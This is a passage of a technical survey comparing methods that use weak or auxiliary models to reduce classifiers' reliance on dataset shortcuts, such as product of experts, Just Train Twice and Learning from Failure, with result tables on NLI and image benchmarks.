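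With the product, annealing raised MNLI accuracy from 80.7% to 81.9% but lowered HANS accuracy from 68.5% to 66.8%. With reweighting, it raised MNLI accuracy from 81.4% to 82.3% and HANS accuracy from 68.6% to 69.7%.

The exponent must not fall too far. When Utama and colleagues tried lower final values on QQP, the gain on PAWS shrank, and at 0 it disappeared. They recommend final values of 0.6 or 0.8. A main model that has trained against the bias for most of the run can still pick it up near the end. Sanh and colleagues point out that their added cross-entropy has an effect similar to lowering the exponent, because the product turns into ordinary cross-entropy as the auxiliary predictions become uniform. However, they keep the mixture constant.

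### Two models trained together

Clark and colleagues first tried the simpler method of training a low-capacity model alone, freezing it, and then training the main model with it in a product of experts. The main model always did poorly, sometimes close to chance. Sanh and colleagues had success with the same method, and the results probably differ because of how much each low-capacity model could learn. On VQA v2, a dataset of questions about images, Clark and colleagues' low-capacity model reached 67% by itself, not far below the full model's 73%. Training the main model in a product with such a model steers it away from valid ways of solving the task.

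Their alternative, Mixed Capacity Ensembling, trains both models from the start. Let h and l be the outputs of the higher- and lower-capacity models, and π the class prior. The ensemble's probabilities e are proportional to h · l · π, and the lower-capacity model's own predictions q are proportional to l · π. The loss is

loss = −log e_y − 0.2 · log q_y

The second term rewards the lower-capacity model for predicting the label by itself, so that model tends to learn the simple patterns. The higher-capacity model can then reduce the loss mainly by learning patterns that the lower-capacity one cannot represent. At test time, the higher-capacity model predicts with h · π.

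This loss alone does not stop the higher-capacity model from learning simple patterns too. Clark and colleagues therefore push the two models' outputs towards being independent given the label, which is the assumption behind the product of experts. Each training step works as follows:

1. Both models compute a short list of features for every example in the batch.
2. A small linear classifier fits the labels as well as it can from the first model's features alone, and another does the same for the second model.
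3. The ensemble multiplies the two classifiers' outputs, and the loss follows from the result.
4. The gradient passes back through the fitting in step 2 and updates both models.

An example with two equally common classes shows why this separates them. Suppose a cue points to class A and is right 80% of the time. If only the lower-capacity model captures the cue, the ensemble gives A a probability of 0.80 and the average loss is 0.50. If both models capture it, each classifier outputs 0.80, multiplying and renormalizing these outputs gives 0.94, and the loss rises to 0.62. Training can lower the loss by removing the cue from one of the models. Without step 2, each model could instead output 0.67, which would also give an ensemble probability of 0.80, and the higher-capacity model would keep half of the bias.

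The table compares this method with standard training, a version without the independence step, and hand-built bias-only models. These use the question type for VQA-CP and only the hypothesis for MNLI.

| Training | VQA-CP test | Held-out VQA-CP training data | MNLI hard | HANS | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 57.7 | 77.0 | 75.6 | 61.0 | 84.3 |
| Mixed capacity, no independence step | 59.1 | 67.6 | 77.2 | 64.3 | 83.4 |
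| Mixed capacity | 68.4 | 74.0 | 77.6 | 64.4 | 83.3 |
| Hand-built bias model | 70.3 | 70.8 | 79.8 | 62.2 | 76.9 |

The independence step made a large difference on VQA-CP and almost none on MNLI. Debiasing with hand-built models worked better on the bias they targeted, by about two points on both VQA-CP and MNLI hard, but reduced in-distribution accuracy far more. Using the hypothesis-only model lowered accuracy on MNLI by 7.4 points and gained little on HANS, which tests a different bias.

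For the VQA-CP figures, Clark and colleagues also used the lower-capacity model at test time, to eliminate answers to which it gave a very low probability. They did this because a question that starts with "How many" properly rules out answers that aren't numbers, and the lower-capacity model may have learned this. Without this step, the score was 66.1%.

The method recovered much less of the hand-built model's gain on photographs. Clark and colleagues tested a classifier of six kinds of animal on images with misleading backgrounds, such as a fish on dry land. Accuracy was 78.4% with standard training, 80.0% with mixed capacity and 87.7% with a hand-built model of image patches. Using the hand-built model lowered in-distribution accuracy by 12 points, while mixed capacity lowered it by less than one.

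The method also depends on the two models differing in capacity. When they were identical, the one in the lower-capacity role often learned the task as well as the other or better, and the results were often worse than with no debiasing.

### A bias model on the main model's own layers

Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, replaced the separate auxiliary network with a small classifier attached to the third of BERT's twelve layers. They chose a low layer because BERT's lower layers mostly encode words and syntax. The classifier gives each word an attention weight and predicts the label from the weighted average of the layer's word representations. It adds 0.5 million parameters to BERT's 110 million and trains at the same time as BERT.

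Each model's predictions determine the example weights used to train the other. If the bias model gives an example's correct label a probability b above 0.8, the example's weight in training the main model is 1 − b. Otherwise its weight is 1. A probability of 0.95 thus gives a weight of 0.05, while 0.79 gives a weight of 1. If the main model gives the correct label a probability below 0.5, that probability becomes the example's weight in training the bias model. Difficult examples therefore have little influence on the bias model until the main model has learned them.

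Ghaddar and colleagues also use the attention weights to set how much random noise they add to the third layer's representation of each word during training. The noise is proportional to the weight that the bias model gives the word, which makes it harder for the layers above to rely on the words that the bias model uses.

| BERT | MNLI | HANS | FEVER | FEVER symmetric, version 1 | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
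| Standard training | 84.5 | 62.4 | 85.6 | 55.1 | 91.0 | 33.5 |
| Full method | 83.2 | 71.2 | 86.9 | 63.8 | 90.2 | 46.5 |
| Without noise | 83.7 | 68.6 | 85.5 | 61.6 | 90.4 | 42.4 |
| Without reweighting the bias model's examples | 81.5 | 64.6 | 83.9 | 60.3 | 89.3 | 39.7 |

Keeping the bias model weak mattered more than the noise. When all its training examples had equal weight, its training accuracy on FEVER rose from 70.8% to 85.7%, so it had learned much more than the bias. It classified 28% of the training examples correctly and with high confidence, up from 16%, and the main model lost most of the training signal from those examples.

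The 71.2% on HANS is higher than the earlier hand-built and weak-learner results that Ghaddar and colleagues list. But they tuned their settings on the challenge sets, which inflates the result. They limited this advantage by using the same settings for all three tasks.

### Known bias against self-found bias

Utama and colleagues compared the two families by keeping the loss the same and changing the source of the auxiliary predictions. The known-bias versions target word overlap for MNLI and QQP and the wording of the claim for FEVER. The table gives MNLI accuracy and the gains over standard training on the challenge sets, measured in F1 for PAWS and accuracy for the others. The self-found versions here don't use annealing.

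| Loss | Source of the bias | MNLI | HANS | FEVER symmetric, version 2 | PAWS, duplicates | PAWS, non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Known | 83.5 | +7.7 | +3.4 | +1.0 | +33.6 |
| Reweighting | Self-found | 81.4 | +7.1 | +2.5 | −5.0 | +52.3 |
| Product | Known | 83.0 | +6.4 | +3.1 | +1.6 | +43.6 |
| Product | Self-found | 80.7 | +7.0 | +2.1 | −4.6 | +51.8 |
| Confidence regularisation | Known | 84.5 | +7.6 | +3.1 | +0.3 | +13.3 |
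| Confidence regularisation | Self-found | 83.9 | +6.2 | +3.0 | +0.5 | +15.5 |

On HANS the two sources differ by at most 1.4 points, which is within the usual variation between training runs. On FEVER the known bias does slightly better with all three losses. The self-found versions lose more on MNLI, by about two points with reweighting and the product.

The large self-found gains on PAWS call for some caution, because a model can improve on non-duplicates simply by calling fewer pairs duplicates. The drop on PAWS duplicates suggests that this is part of what happened. On ordinary QQP data, the product also lowered F1 on duplicates, from 87.9 to 84.3 with the known bias and to 77.4 with the self-found one. Annealing brought the self-found score back up to 80.7.

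Removing one bias might make a model worse in other respects. Utama and colleagues tested for this by training models on MNLI with confidence regularisation and evaluating them on four other inference datasets.

| Dataset | Standard training | Known bias | Self-found bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 55.2 | +1.2 | +3.0 |
| RTE | 63.6 | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| GLUE diagnostic set | 58.6 | −0.6 | +0.4 |
| SciTail | 65.4 | +1.4 | +0.4 |

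Debiasing against word overlap alone hurt performance on two datasets, while debiasing against automatically identified biases improved it on all four. Utama and colleagues say this is because the automatic method addresses several biases at once. The evidence is weak, since most of these differences are below one point and are reported without standard deviations.

Sanh and colleagues ran a similar test and got the opposite result. They trained on SNLI, evaluated on seven other sets, and compared their gains with the published gains of a hand-built product of experts. The hand-built version had improved on all seven, by 0.4 to 3.8 points. Their product of experts with TinyBERT gained 4.4 points on SciTail and 4.6 on a set about semantic roles, but lost 6.1 on the GLUE diagnostic set, 3.1 on the hard part of SNLI and 1.3 on a third set. Adding cross-entropy removed two of these three drops.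 So one experiment with small effects supports the claim that self-found biases transfer better, and this one contradicts it.

Modarressi and colleagues provide the cleanest comparison on FEVER because they ran both versions themselves. Their fixed mixture of product and cross-entropy, described earlier, reached 65.2% on the symmetric test with a claim-only BERT. A similar mixture with TinyBERT as the auxiliary model reached 62.6% and was also slightly worse on ordinary examples. The difference is suggestive but not conclusive, since the standard deviations are more than two points.

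In the same reruns, using the small model gave better results on HANS. The product with TinyBERT reached 68.0%, close to the published figure, while the better of two jointly trained hand-built methods reached 66.1%. On MNLI, the hand-built method did better, with 83.9% compared with 81.1% with TinyBERT.

### What each version costs

A weak learner mainly saves human work, since nobody has to analyse each dataset for its biases. People choose only the learner's size or the amount of training data, although that choice matters a great deal.

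Most of these methods add little computation. A linear classifier over a few word-overlap features trains almost instantly, but a hypothesis-only BERT takes about as much training as the main model. TinyBERT is less than 4% of BERT's size. Utama and colleagues' copy is full size but trains on so few examples that most of its computation is one round of predictions over the training set. Mixed capacity training takes about 1.3 times as long as standard training for BERT and twice as long for an image network, because it fits classifiers on every batch. Ghaddar and colleagues report no effect on training time.

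The table shows the cost in MNLI accuracy next to the gain on HANS, with each paper's own standard model as the starting point.

| Auxiliary model | Training of the main model | MNLI | HANS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-built word-overlap model (2019) | Product | 84.2 → 83.0 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
| TinyBERT (Sanh and colleagues) | Product | 84.5 → 81.4 | 62.4 → 68.8 |
| TinyBERT (Sanh and colleagues) | Product plus cross-entropy | 84.5 → 83.3 | 62.4 → 67.9 |
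| BERT with 2,000 examples (Utama and colleagues) | Product | 84.5 → 80.7 | 61.5 → 68.5 |
| BERT with 2,000 examples (Utama and colleagues) | Annealed reweighting | 84.5 → 82.3 | 61.5 → 69.7 |
| Smaller model trained jointly (Clark and colleagues) | Product with independence step | 84.3 → 83.3 | 61.0 → 64.4 |
| Classifier on BERT's third layer (Ghaddar and colleagues) | Reweighting and noise | 84.5 → 83.2 | 62.4 → 71.2 |

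A plain product of experts with a weak learner lowers MNLI accuracy by three to four points, compared with about one point with the hand-built model. The refinements reduce the drop to between one and two points.

### Newer comparisons

Every row in that table uses BERT as the main model, and later work often repeats the same figures. *DBR*, from 2025, lists scores for reweighting, product of experts and confidence regularisation that match Utama and colleagues' 2020 results for self-found biases. Its own method masks suspected shortcut words and trains BERT to make similar predictions with and without them. That method reached 68.6% on HANS with no loss on MNLI.

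In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) used a language model, rather than a person, to name the biases. They gave 5,000 unlabelled MNLI examples to GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, and asked it for surface patterns, each written as a one-line program that tests whether an example has the pattern. Statistical tests reduced 625 candidates to 10, including word overlap and negation. GPT-4o then rewrote examples to remove a pattern without changing their meaning, and the researchers measured whether the classifier's prediction changed. BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns. The whole search cost under $10 in language-model fees.

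These patterns can serve as the features of a bias-only model. BERT trained in a product of experts with such a model reached 63.8% on HANS, compared with 52.4% after standard training and 58.2% with *Just Train Twice*, which gives extra weight to the examples that a first model misclassifies. *Just Train Twice* lowered accuracy on SNLI from 80.1% to 75.4%, while the product of experts left it unchanged.

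This result favours named biases, but the two methods use different losses as well as different auxiliary models. The baseline is also unusually low. The debiased model's 63.8% is only about one point above what Modarressi and colleagues got from BERT with standard training. Part of the gain may therefore offset training settings that work poorly for HANS.

If a language model can find and describe biases this easily, the human work saved by using a weak learner matters less. But the search can only find patterns that fit in a short program. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it can't detect biases of topic or style, which a weak learner might still pick up.

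Their experiments also show that the results depend heavily on the main model. RoBERTa, a 2019 successor to BERT with more pretraining, reached 74.5% on HANS after standard training, higher than any debiased BERT in the table above. The product raised this to 78.0%. RoBERTa relied on only six of the ten patterns, so a bias-only model that suits one main model may target biases that another doesn't have.

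The ranking of methods also changed with the task. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled for toxicity, the product raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 66.0%, but retraining only the last layer on balanced groups reached 71.8%. Ravuru and Srivastava left *Just Train Twice* out of this comparison because BERT misclassified only about 3% of the examples, too few for the method to work with.

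HANS, PAWS and the symmetric test all measure biases for which researchers had already built models by hand. A weak learner should have its advantage on biases that no one has modeled by hand, which these tests don't measure. Tests on other datasets come closer to measuring that advantage, but their results so far conflict.

Real data can also contain several biases at once. *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles* (2025) tested language models on two datasets that combine multiple simple biases. The models did much worse on them than on HANS, and worst on the dataset with the most biases. Larger models were more robust, but existing debiasing methods performed poorly on that dataset.

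## How do early-stopped and bias-amplified models find the examples that matter?

Methods for language tasks mostly use a weak learner's probabilities, either in a product of experts or as example weights. Methods for images more often find the training examples a weak learner gets wrong and give them more influence on the main model. Most of this work builds on two algorithms. Learning from Failure (LfF; Nam et al.) keeps its auxiliary network biased by changing the network's loss, while Just Train Twice (JTT; Liu et al.) uses the ordinary loss and stops the auxiliary network early.

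### Learning from Failure

LfF trains two networks side by side on the same batches. The auxiliary network minimises generalised cross-entropy, a loss that other researchers had designed for data with wrong labels:

GCE = (1 − p_y^q) / q

Here p_y is the network's probability for the correct label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the loss becomes ordinary cross-entropy. The gradient of this loss is the cross-entropy gradient multiplied by p_y^q, a weight that is larger for examples whose correct label the network already considers likely. The table shows the size of the gradient on the correct class's logit with q = 0.7, a common choice.

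| Probability of the correct label | Pull under cross-entropy | Pull under GCE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.04 |

Under cross-entropy, the examples a network gets most wrong have the largest effect on its training, which is how it eventually learns the exceptions to a bias. Under GCE, an example has the largest effect when the network gives its correct label a probability of about 0.41, and the effect shrinks as the probability falls below that. If the auxiliary network relies on colour and gives the correct label of an oddly coloured digit a probability of 0.01, that digit has almost no further effect, so the network keeps using colour however long it trains.

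The main network minimises cross-entropy with a weight on each example, which Nam and colleagues call relative difficulty:

W = auxiliary loss / (auxiliary loss + main loss)

Both losses in this formula are ordinary cross-entropy. Each training step then has four parts:

1. Draw a batch of examples.
2. Update the auxiliary network with GCE.
3. Compute W for each example from the two networks' losses.
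4. Update the main network with cross-entropy multiplied by W.

At the start, the two networks do about equally badly, so every weight is near 0.5. Suppose they later give these probabilities to the correct digit.

| Image | Auxiliary network | Main network | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit in its usual colour | 0.99 (loss 0.01) | 0.60 (loss 0.51) | 0.02 |
| Digit in an unusual colour | 0.01 (loss 4.61) | 0.30 (loss 1.20) | 0.79 |

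The oddly coloured digit now counts about 41 times as much as the other one. If 99.5% of the images are bias-aligned, the conflicting ones would have about 17% of the total weight instead of 0.5%. The weights keep changing. If the main network comes to fit the first image as well as the auxiliary network does, W returns to 0.5, but by then the image contributes very little gradient.

Nam and colleagues tested LfF on images where the bias feature was unrelated to the label. Group DRO, which received the bias labels, is included for comparison.

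| Bias-aligned share of training data | Colored MNIST: standard | LfF | Group DRO | Corrupted CIFAR-10: standard | LfF | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77.6 | 85.4 | 84.5 | 45.2 | 60.0 | 53.2 |
| 98% | 62.3 | 80.5 | 76.3 | 30.2 | 49.4 | 40.2 |
| 99% | 50.3 | 74.0 | 71.3 | 22.7 | 41.4 | 32.1 |
| 99.5% | 35.3 | 63.4 | 59.7 | 17.9 | 31.7 | 29.3 |

LfF did better than group DRO in every row. This is less surprising given that group DRO optimizes worst-group accuracy, while this test measures average accuracy over all combinations. LfF's 63.4% is still far below the 96.4% that the same kind of network reached after training on unbiased digits.

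The method needs the GCE loss. When Nam and colleagues trained the auxiliary network with ordinary cross-entropy instead, accuracy on Colored MNIST with 99% aligned images was 49.9%, no better than standard training. The auxiliary network then got about half of the bias-conflicting images right, so its loss no longer distinguished them from the aligned ones. When trained with GCE, it was close to random guessing on the bias-conflicting images.

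Results on photographs were more mixed. On CelebA, LfF raised accuracy on bias-conflicting faces from 52.5% to 81.2% for hair colour, but only from 33.8% to 45.5% for heavy makeup. Gender was the bias in both tasks. Nam and colleagues also built BAR, a set of photographs of six actions in which every training image shows the action in its typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall. LfF raised accuracy on images of actions in atypical places from 51.9% to 63.0%. The reason is unclear, because the training set has no bias-conflicting images to find. LfF may have given more weight to images in which the place is hard to see. Standard training from a pretrained network reached 63.2% on the same test in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Disagreement Probability* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2024).

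### Just Train Twice

JTT finishes with the auxiliary model before the main model starts:

1. Train a network by standard training for T epochs.
2. Run it on the training set and collect the error set, which is every example it misclassifies.
3. Build a new training set with λ copies of each example in the error set and one copy of every other example.
4. Train the main model on the new set by standard training.

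Setting λ = 1 gives standard training. Liu and colleagues tuned on the labelled validation data and chose 60 epochs and 100 copies for Waterbirds, one epoch and 50 copies for CelebA, and two epochs and six copies for the two language datasets.

Sixty epochs still worked as early stopping because the learning rate was a hundredth of the one chosen for standard training. A strong penalty on large weights also kept the network from fitting the exceptions. On Waterbirds, JTT did well when this network trained for 40 to 60 epochs. It did worse with more training, because the network made too few mistakes, and with less, because it made mistakes of every kind. *Revisiting the Dataset Bias Problem from a Statistical Perspective* (2024) describes the same trade-off for another weighting method.

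The table gives worst-group accuracy from Liu and colleagues' comparison. The bias feature for MNLI here is negation. The CivilComments groups depend on whether a comment is toxic and which of eight demographic identities it mentions.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
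| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |
| Share of the gap that JTT closes | 75% | 81% | 48% | 95% |

JTT lowered average accuracy from 97.3% to 93.3% on Waterbirds and from 95.6% to 88.0% on CelebA. The LfF scores are less certain than the others because a later paper lists LfF's worst-group accuracy on CelebA as 70.6%.

Both algorithms take more compute than standard training. Fazla and Hashemi estimate that they take twice as much, assuming both models train for the full number of epochs. This estimate is only rough for JTT, because its first stage is shorter, but the copies make each epoch of the second stage longer, about six times as long on Waterbirds.

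### Inside the error set

Liu and colleagues used the bias labels afterwards to check which examples JTT had placed in its error set. On Waterbirds, the error set contained 49 of the 56 training images of waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the error set, so it held about 257 images in total.

The figures for the other groups are calculated from what the researchers call enrichment, a group's share of the error set divided by its share of the training set. Landbirds on water, for example, are 3.8% of the training set and have an enrichment of 6.97, so they are about 27% of the error set, or 69 images. The last column shows the make-up of the training set after JTT has copied the error set 100 times.

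| Group | Training images | In the error set (approximate) | Share of training set | Share after copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 49 | 1% | 16% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 69 | 4% | 23% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 136 | 22% | 48% |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 4 | 73% | 13% |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, which are bias-aligned. Liu and colleagues attribute this to label imbalance. Only 23% of the training images show waterbirds, so a briefly trained network tends to predict "landbird" when it is uncertain.

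When Liu and colleagues removed these apparent false alarms from the error set, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.7%. The false alarms may do more than balance the labels. After copying, waterbirds are 56% of the birds on land and 67% of the birds on water, so waterbird is the best guess on both backgrounds. If the 136 waterbirds on water had only one copy each, waterbirds would still be 56% of the birds on land but only 13% of those on water. Water would then be strong evidence for a landbird, and JTT would have reversed the original bias.

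The particular images in the error set hardly matter. Liu and colleagues replaced each one with a random image from the same group, which leaves every number in the table unchanged, and worst-group accuracy fell only to 86.0%. So at least on Waterbirds, the first model helps by correcting group proportions, and it doesn't need to find especially informative images.

The error sets for the other datasets look quite different.

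| Dataset | Share of the worst group that JTT catches | Worst group's share of the error set | Worst group's share of the training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 87.5% | 19.1% | 1.2% |
| CelebA | 94.7% | 9.4% | 0.9% |
| MNLI | 67.1% | 2.2% | 1.0% |
| CivilComments | 96.9% | 7.8% | 0.9% |

On CelebA, the same arithmetic gives an error set of about 14,000 faces. Roughly three quarters of them are blond women, so JTT again collects mainly examples with the rarer label.

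On MNLI, the worst group is neutral pairs with a negation word. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (2026) counts 1,992 of them among about 206,000 training pairs, which implies that the error set contains nearly 30% of the training data. Most of the first model's errors were ordinary mistakes on a hard task, unrelated to negation. JTT also closed the smallest part of the gap on this dataset.

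The CivilComments result is weak evidence that JTT can find a bias. Toxic comments were about 8.5 times as common in the error set as in the training data, whichever identity they mentioned, and non-toxic comments were almost absent, so JTT was in effect repeating the toxic comments. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that balancing the two labels does about as well as group DRO on this dataset.

### Fixed or changing weights

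JTT collects its error set once, while LfF recomputes its weights at every step. Liu and colleagues tested repeated updates to JTT on Waterbirds by periodically replacing the error set with the main model's current mistakes. Worst-group accuracy was lower with updates every 10 or 20 epochs (77.1% and 72.1%) than with updates every 30 or 50 (86.8% and 88.6%). A likely reason is that the main model soon gets the bias-conflicting images right, and they then lose their extra copies.

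An older method, CVaR DRO, has the same weakness. It trains without bias labels, minimising the average loss over the fraction of examples that currently have the highest loss. It reached 75.9% on Waterbirds and 64.4% on CelebA. At some points in training on Waterbirds, its high-loss fraction included as few as 20% of the waterbirds on land, while JTT's error set always included nearly 90%.

LfF avoids part of this problem because its weights depend on a separate network that stays biased. But Liu and colleagues object that updating two networks in turn generally makes training less stable.

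### Committees of weak learners

Each algorithm depends on a single auxiliary model, whose mistakes vary from run to run. In *Learning Debiased Classifier with Biased Committee*, Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2022) found that the share of bias-conflicting faces among a biased model's mistakes on CelebA changed a great deal with the learning rate. Even at a fixed learning rate, the share differed by up to four percentage points between runs with different random starting weights.

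Their method, LWBC, uses a committee of 30 or 40 small classifiers instead. Each trains on its own small random sample of the training set, and most samples contain mainly bias-aligned examples. The weight of an example in the main model's training depends on the share c of the committee that classifies it correctly:

weight = 1 / (c + 0.02)

An example that all 40 members get right has a weight of 0.98, one that half get right has a weight of 1.9, and one that none get right has a weight of 50. If just one member gets an example right, its weight is 22.

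Each committee member also trains to imitate the main model's outputs on examples outside its own sample, so examples that the main model has learned gradually lose weight. This resembles the frequent updates that harmed JTT, but each member still trains on the true labels of its own sample, which may keep the committee biased enough to be useful.

LWBC reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on CelebA with a smaller network than JTT used. The classifiers in its committee all share a frozen image network, which Kim and colleagues trained without class labels, hoping it would pick up less of the bias. The frozen network alone was not enough on CelebA, where standard training on top of it reached only 38.5%. On ImageNet-A, a challenge set of natural photographs, it accounted for most of the gain, raising accuracy from 24.9% to 34.2%. Adding the committee raised accuracy to 36.0%.

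Chest X-rays have served as a test outside the usual benchmarks. *Pseudo Bias-Balanced Learning for Debiased Chest X-ray Classification* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022) took 99% of its pneumonia cases from one hospital collection and 99% of its healthy cases from another, so a model could succeed by recognising the source. An auxiliary network was trained with GCE, and its predictions were used in place of the missing bias labels. The main model was then trained with a loss that multiplies its probabilities by how common each diagnosis is for the presumed source, which is equivalent to a product of experts. *Medical Image Debiasing by Learning Adaptive Agreement from a Biased Council* (2024) used a group of biased classifiers on the same data.

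The scores are AUC in percent, the chance that the model ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random healthy one, so guessing scores 50.

| Method | Bias-aligned images | Bias-conflicting images | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 99.0 | 4.9 | 52.0 |
| JTT | 97.0 | 19.5 | 58.3 |
| LfF | 77.5 | 64.4 | 70.9 |
| Presumed bias labels | 72.4 | 77.6 | 75.0 |
| Council of biased classifiers | 75.1 | 81.2 | 78.2 |
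| Group DRO, with true bias labels | 74.3 | 85.2 | 79.7 |

JTT barely helped here, so its lead over LfF on the standard benchmarks does not hold everywhere. LfF also improved results on images from a third hospital collection, raising AUC from 71.6 with standard training to 87.7 when 90% of the training images were aligned.

In a second X-ray task, gender predicted the diagnosis in eight out of nine training images. Standard training averaged 83.3 and LfF 83.1. Even group DRO reached only 84.9, so there was little bias to remove.

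### Graded weights and a biased start

JTT treats an example that the first model narrowly misclassified in the same way as one it got badly wrong. Han and colleagues replace this yes-or-no decision with a probability. Their method, DPR, draws each training example with a probability proportional to

1 − b_y

where b_y is the auxiliary model's probability for the correct label. This is the weight that Clark and colleagues had used with hand-built models in 2019. The auxiliary model here is a network trained with GCE, so nobody has to know the bias. If it gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 on aligned examples and 0.01 on conflicting ones, and only 0.5% of examples are conflicting, a third of the draws will be conflicting.

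Han and colleagues derive the rule from a simplified form of group DRO, which minimises the larger of two average losses, one over all bias-aligned examples and one over all bias-conflicting ones. If the conflicting loss is larger, this means minimising the average loss over the conflicting examples alone. That average equals a weighted average over the whole training set, with each example weighted in proportion to its probability of being conflicting. Since this probability is unknown, they use the auxiliary model's disagreement with the label as an estimate.

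The derivation holds only while the main model does worse on conflicting examples. A new or pretrained network does about equally well on conflicting and bias-aligned examples, so Han and colleagues start the main model as a copy of the biased auxiliary model. They also vary the images with random crops, rotations and colour changes, because repeatedly drawing the same few conflicting images adds no variety.

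They tested these parts on Colored MNIST and Biased FFHQ, a set of faces that the model classifies as young or old, with gender as the bias feature. In both datasets, only 0.5% of training images conflict with the bias. The scores are accuracy on unbiased digits for Colored MNIST and on bias-conflicting faces for Biased FFHQ.

| Added to the resampling | Colored MNIST | Biased FFHQ |
|---|---|---|
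| Nothing | 66.1 | 54.6 |
| GCE and varied images | 66.5 | 55.6 |
| Biased start | 89.1 | 57.5 |
| Biased start and GCE | 95.9 | 63.4 |
| Biased start, GCE and varied images | 97.5 | 76.8 |

On the digits, the biased start matters most. On the faces, varying the images contributes 13.4 of the 22.2 points gained, so much of DPR's advantage there has little to do with how it finds the conflicting examples. JTT reached 56.1% on the same faces, about the same as standard training (55.9%). The Colored MNIST scores are not comparable with those of Nam and colleagues, because standard training reaches 60.9% on this version of the dataset.

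### Comparing pairs of examples

Instead of repeating the first model's mistakes, Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues (2022), in *Correct-N-Contrast*, use its predictions to choose which images to compare. For each image, called the anchor, they draw two kinds of partner:

- Positives have the same label as the anchor but a different prediction from the first model.
- Negatives have a different label but the same prediction.

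Suppose the anchor is a waterbird on water that the first model classifies as a waterbird. A typical positive is another waterbird, but on land, where the first model misclassifies it as a landbird. A typical negative is a landbird that is also on water, where the first model misclassifies it as a waterbird.

The main model converts each image into a list of numbers z, its representation. For an anchor z and one positive z⁺, the contrastive loss is

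−log [ exp(z · z⁺ / τ) / (sum of exp(z · z′ / τ) over all positives and negatives z′) ]

where τ is a constant. The loss is low when the anchor's representation is close to those of the positives and far from those of the negatives. The main model can achieve this only by representing the bird and ignoring the background. Training combines this loss, averaged over the positives, with ordinary cross-entropy.

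Zhang and colleagues also prove a bound that supports the approach. Within one class, the gap between the worst group's loss and the average loss is at most a constant times the average distance between the groups' representations, plus a term that shrinks as the groups get larger. So if the distance is small and no group is tiny, the gap must also be small.

| Worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds | CelebA |
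|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 62.6 | 47.7 |
| JTT | 83.8 | 81.5 |
| Contrastive loss, pairs chosen by label only | 62.3 | 61.5 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| Correct-N-Contrast with true bias labels | 90.1 | 89.2 |
| Group DRO | 89.9 | 88.9 |

Choosing the pairs by label alone brought no improvement on Waterbirds, so the improvement comes from the first model's predictions. Those predictions matched the background on 94.7% of the Waterbirds images and the gender on 84.0% of the CelebA images. Replacing them with true bias labels added only 1.6 points on Waterbirds and 0.4 on CelebA.

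Two other results are less favourable to LfF. On CivilComments, it raised worst-group accuracy from 58.6% to 68.9% but lowered average accuracy from 92.1% to 81.7%. On a five-class version of Colored MNIST with 99.5% aligned images, it had 0.0% worst-group accuracy and 25.0% average accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with its success on the ten-class version. JTT and Correct-N-Contrast both had average accuracy over 90% on the five-class version.

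### Making new bias-conflicting examples

Weighting can't help if the training set has no bias-conflicting examples. In *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 82.2% on Waterbirds, but only 27.6% when the training set had no waterbirds on land or landbirds on water. Several recent methods therefore create examples that break the correlation between the bias and the label.

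*Model Debiasing by Learnable Data Augmentation* (Morerio, Ragonesi and Murino, 2024) begins much like JTT. It trains a network until training accuracy reaches a chosen level, then splits the training set into the examples the network gets right and those it gets wrong. A target accuracy carries over between datasets more easily than a number of epochs. On Corrupted CIFAR-10, when training accuracy reached 75%, whether the network got an example right had a correlation of about 0.6 with whether the example was bias-aligned.

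They then create new, more neutral examples by taking weighted averages of examples from the two parts. Training also adjusts the weights so that the new examples are hard for the main model to classify. This method still needs some bias-conflicting examples to start from.

Image generators and editors remove that requirement. *BiasEdit* (2026) detects attributes correlated with a class and edits them in the training images. It greatly improved accuracy on bias-conflicting test images even when every training image was bias-aligned, a setting in which the other methods often did worse than random guessing. *SAGE* (2026) adds generated images to the training set. Among methods that use no bias labels even for validation, it exceeded the previous best worst-group accuracy by 0.8 points on Waterbirds and 7.7 on CelebA. Besides the biased data, both methods rely on what the generator learned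 from its own much larger training set.

### Worst-group results in 2025 and 2026

The next table puts published worst-group accuracies together. They come from different experiments, so differences of a point or two mean little.

| Method | Year | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | – | 72.6 | 47.2 |
| LfF | 2020 | 78.0 | 77.2 |
| JTT | 2021 | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| Correct-N-Contrast | 2022 | 88.5 | 88.8 |
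| LWBC | 2022 | – | 85.5 |
| DPR | 2024 | – | 88.9 |
| NSF | 2025 | 91.1 | 84.3 |
| Group DRO, with bias labels in training | 2019 | 91.4 | 88.9 |

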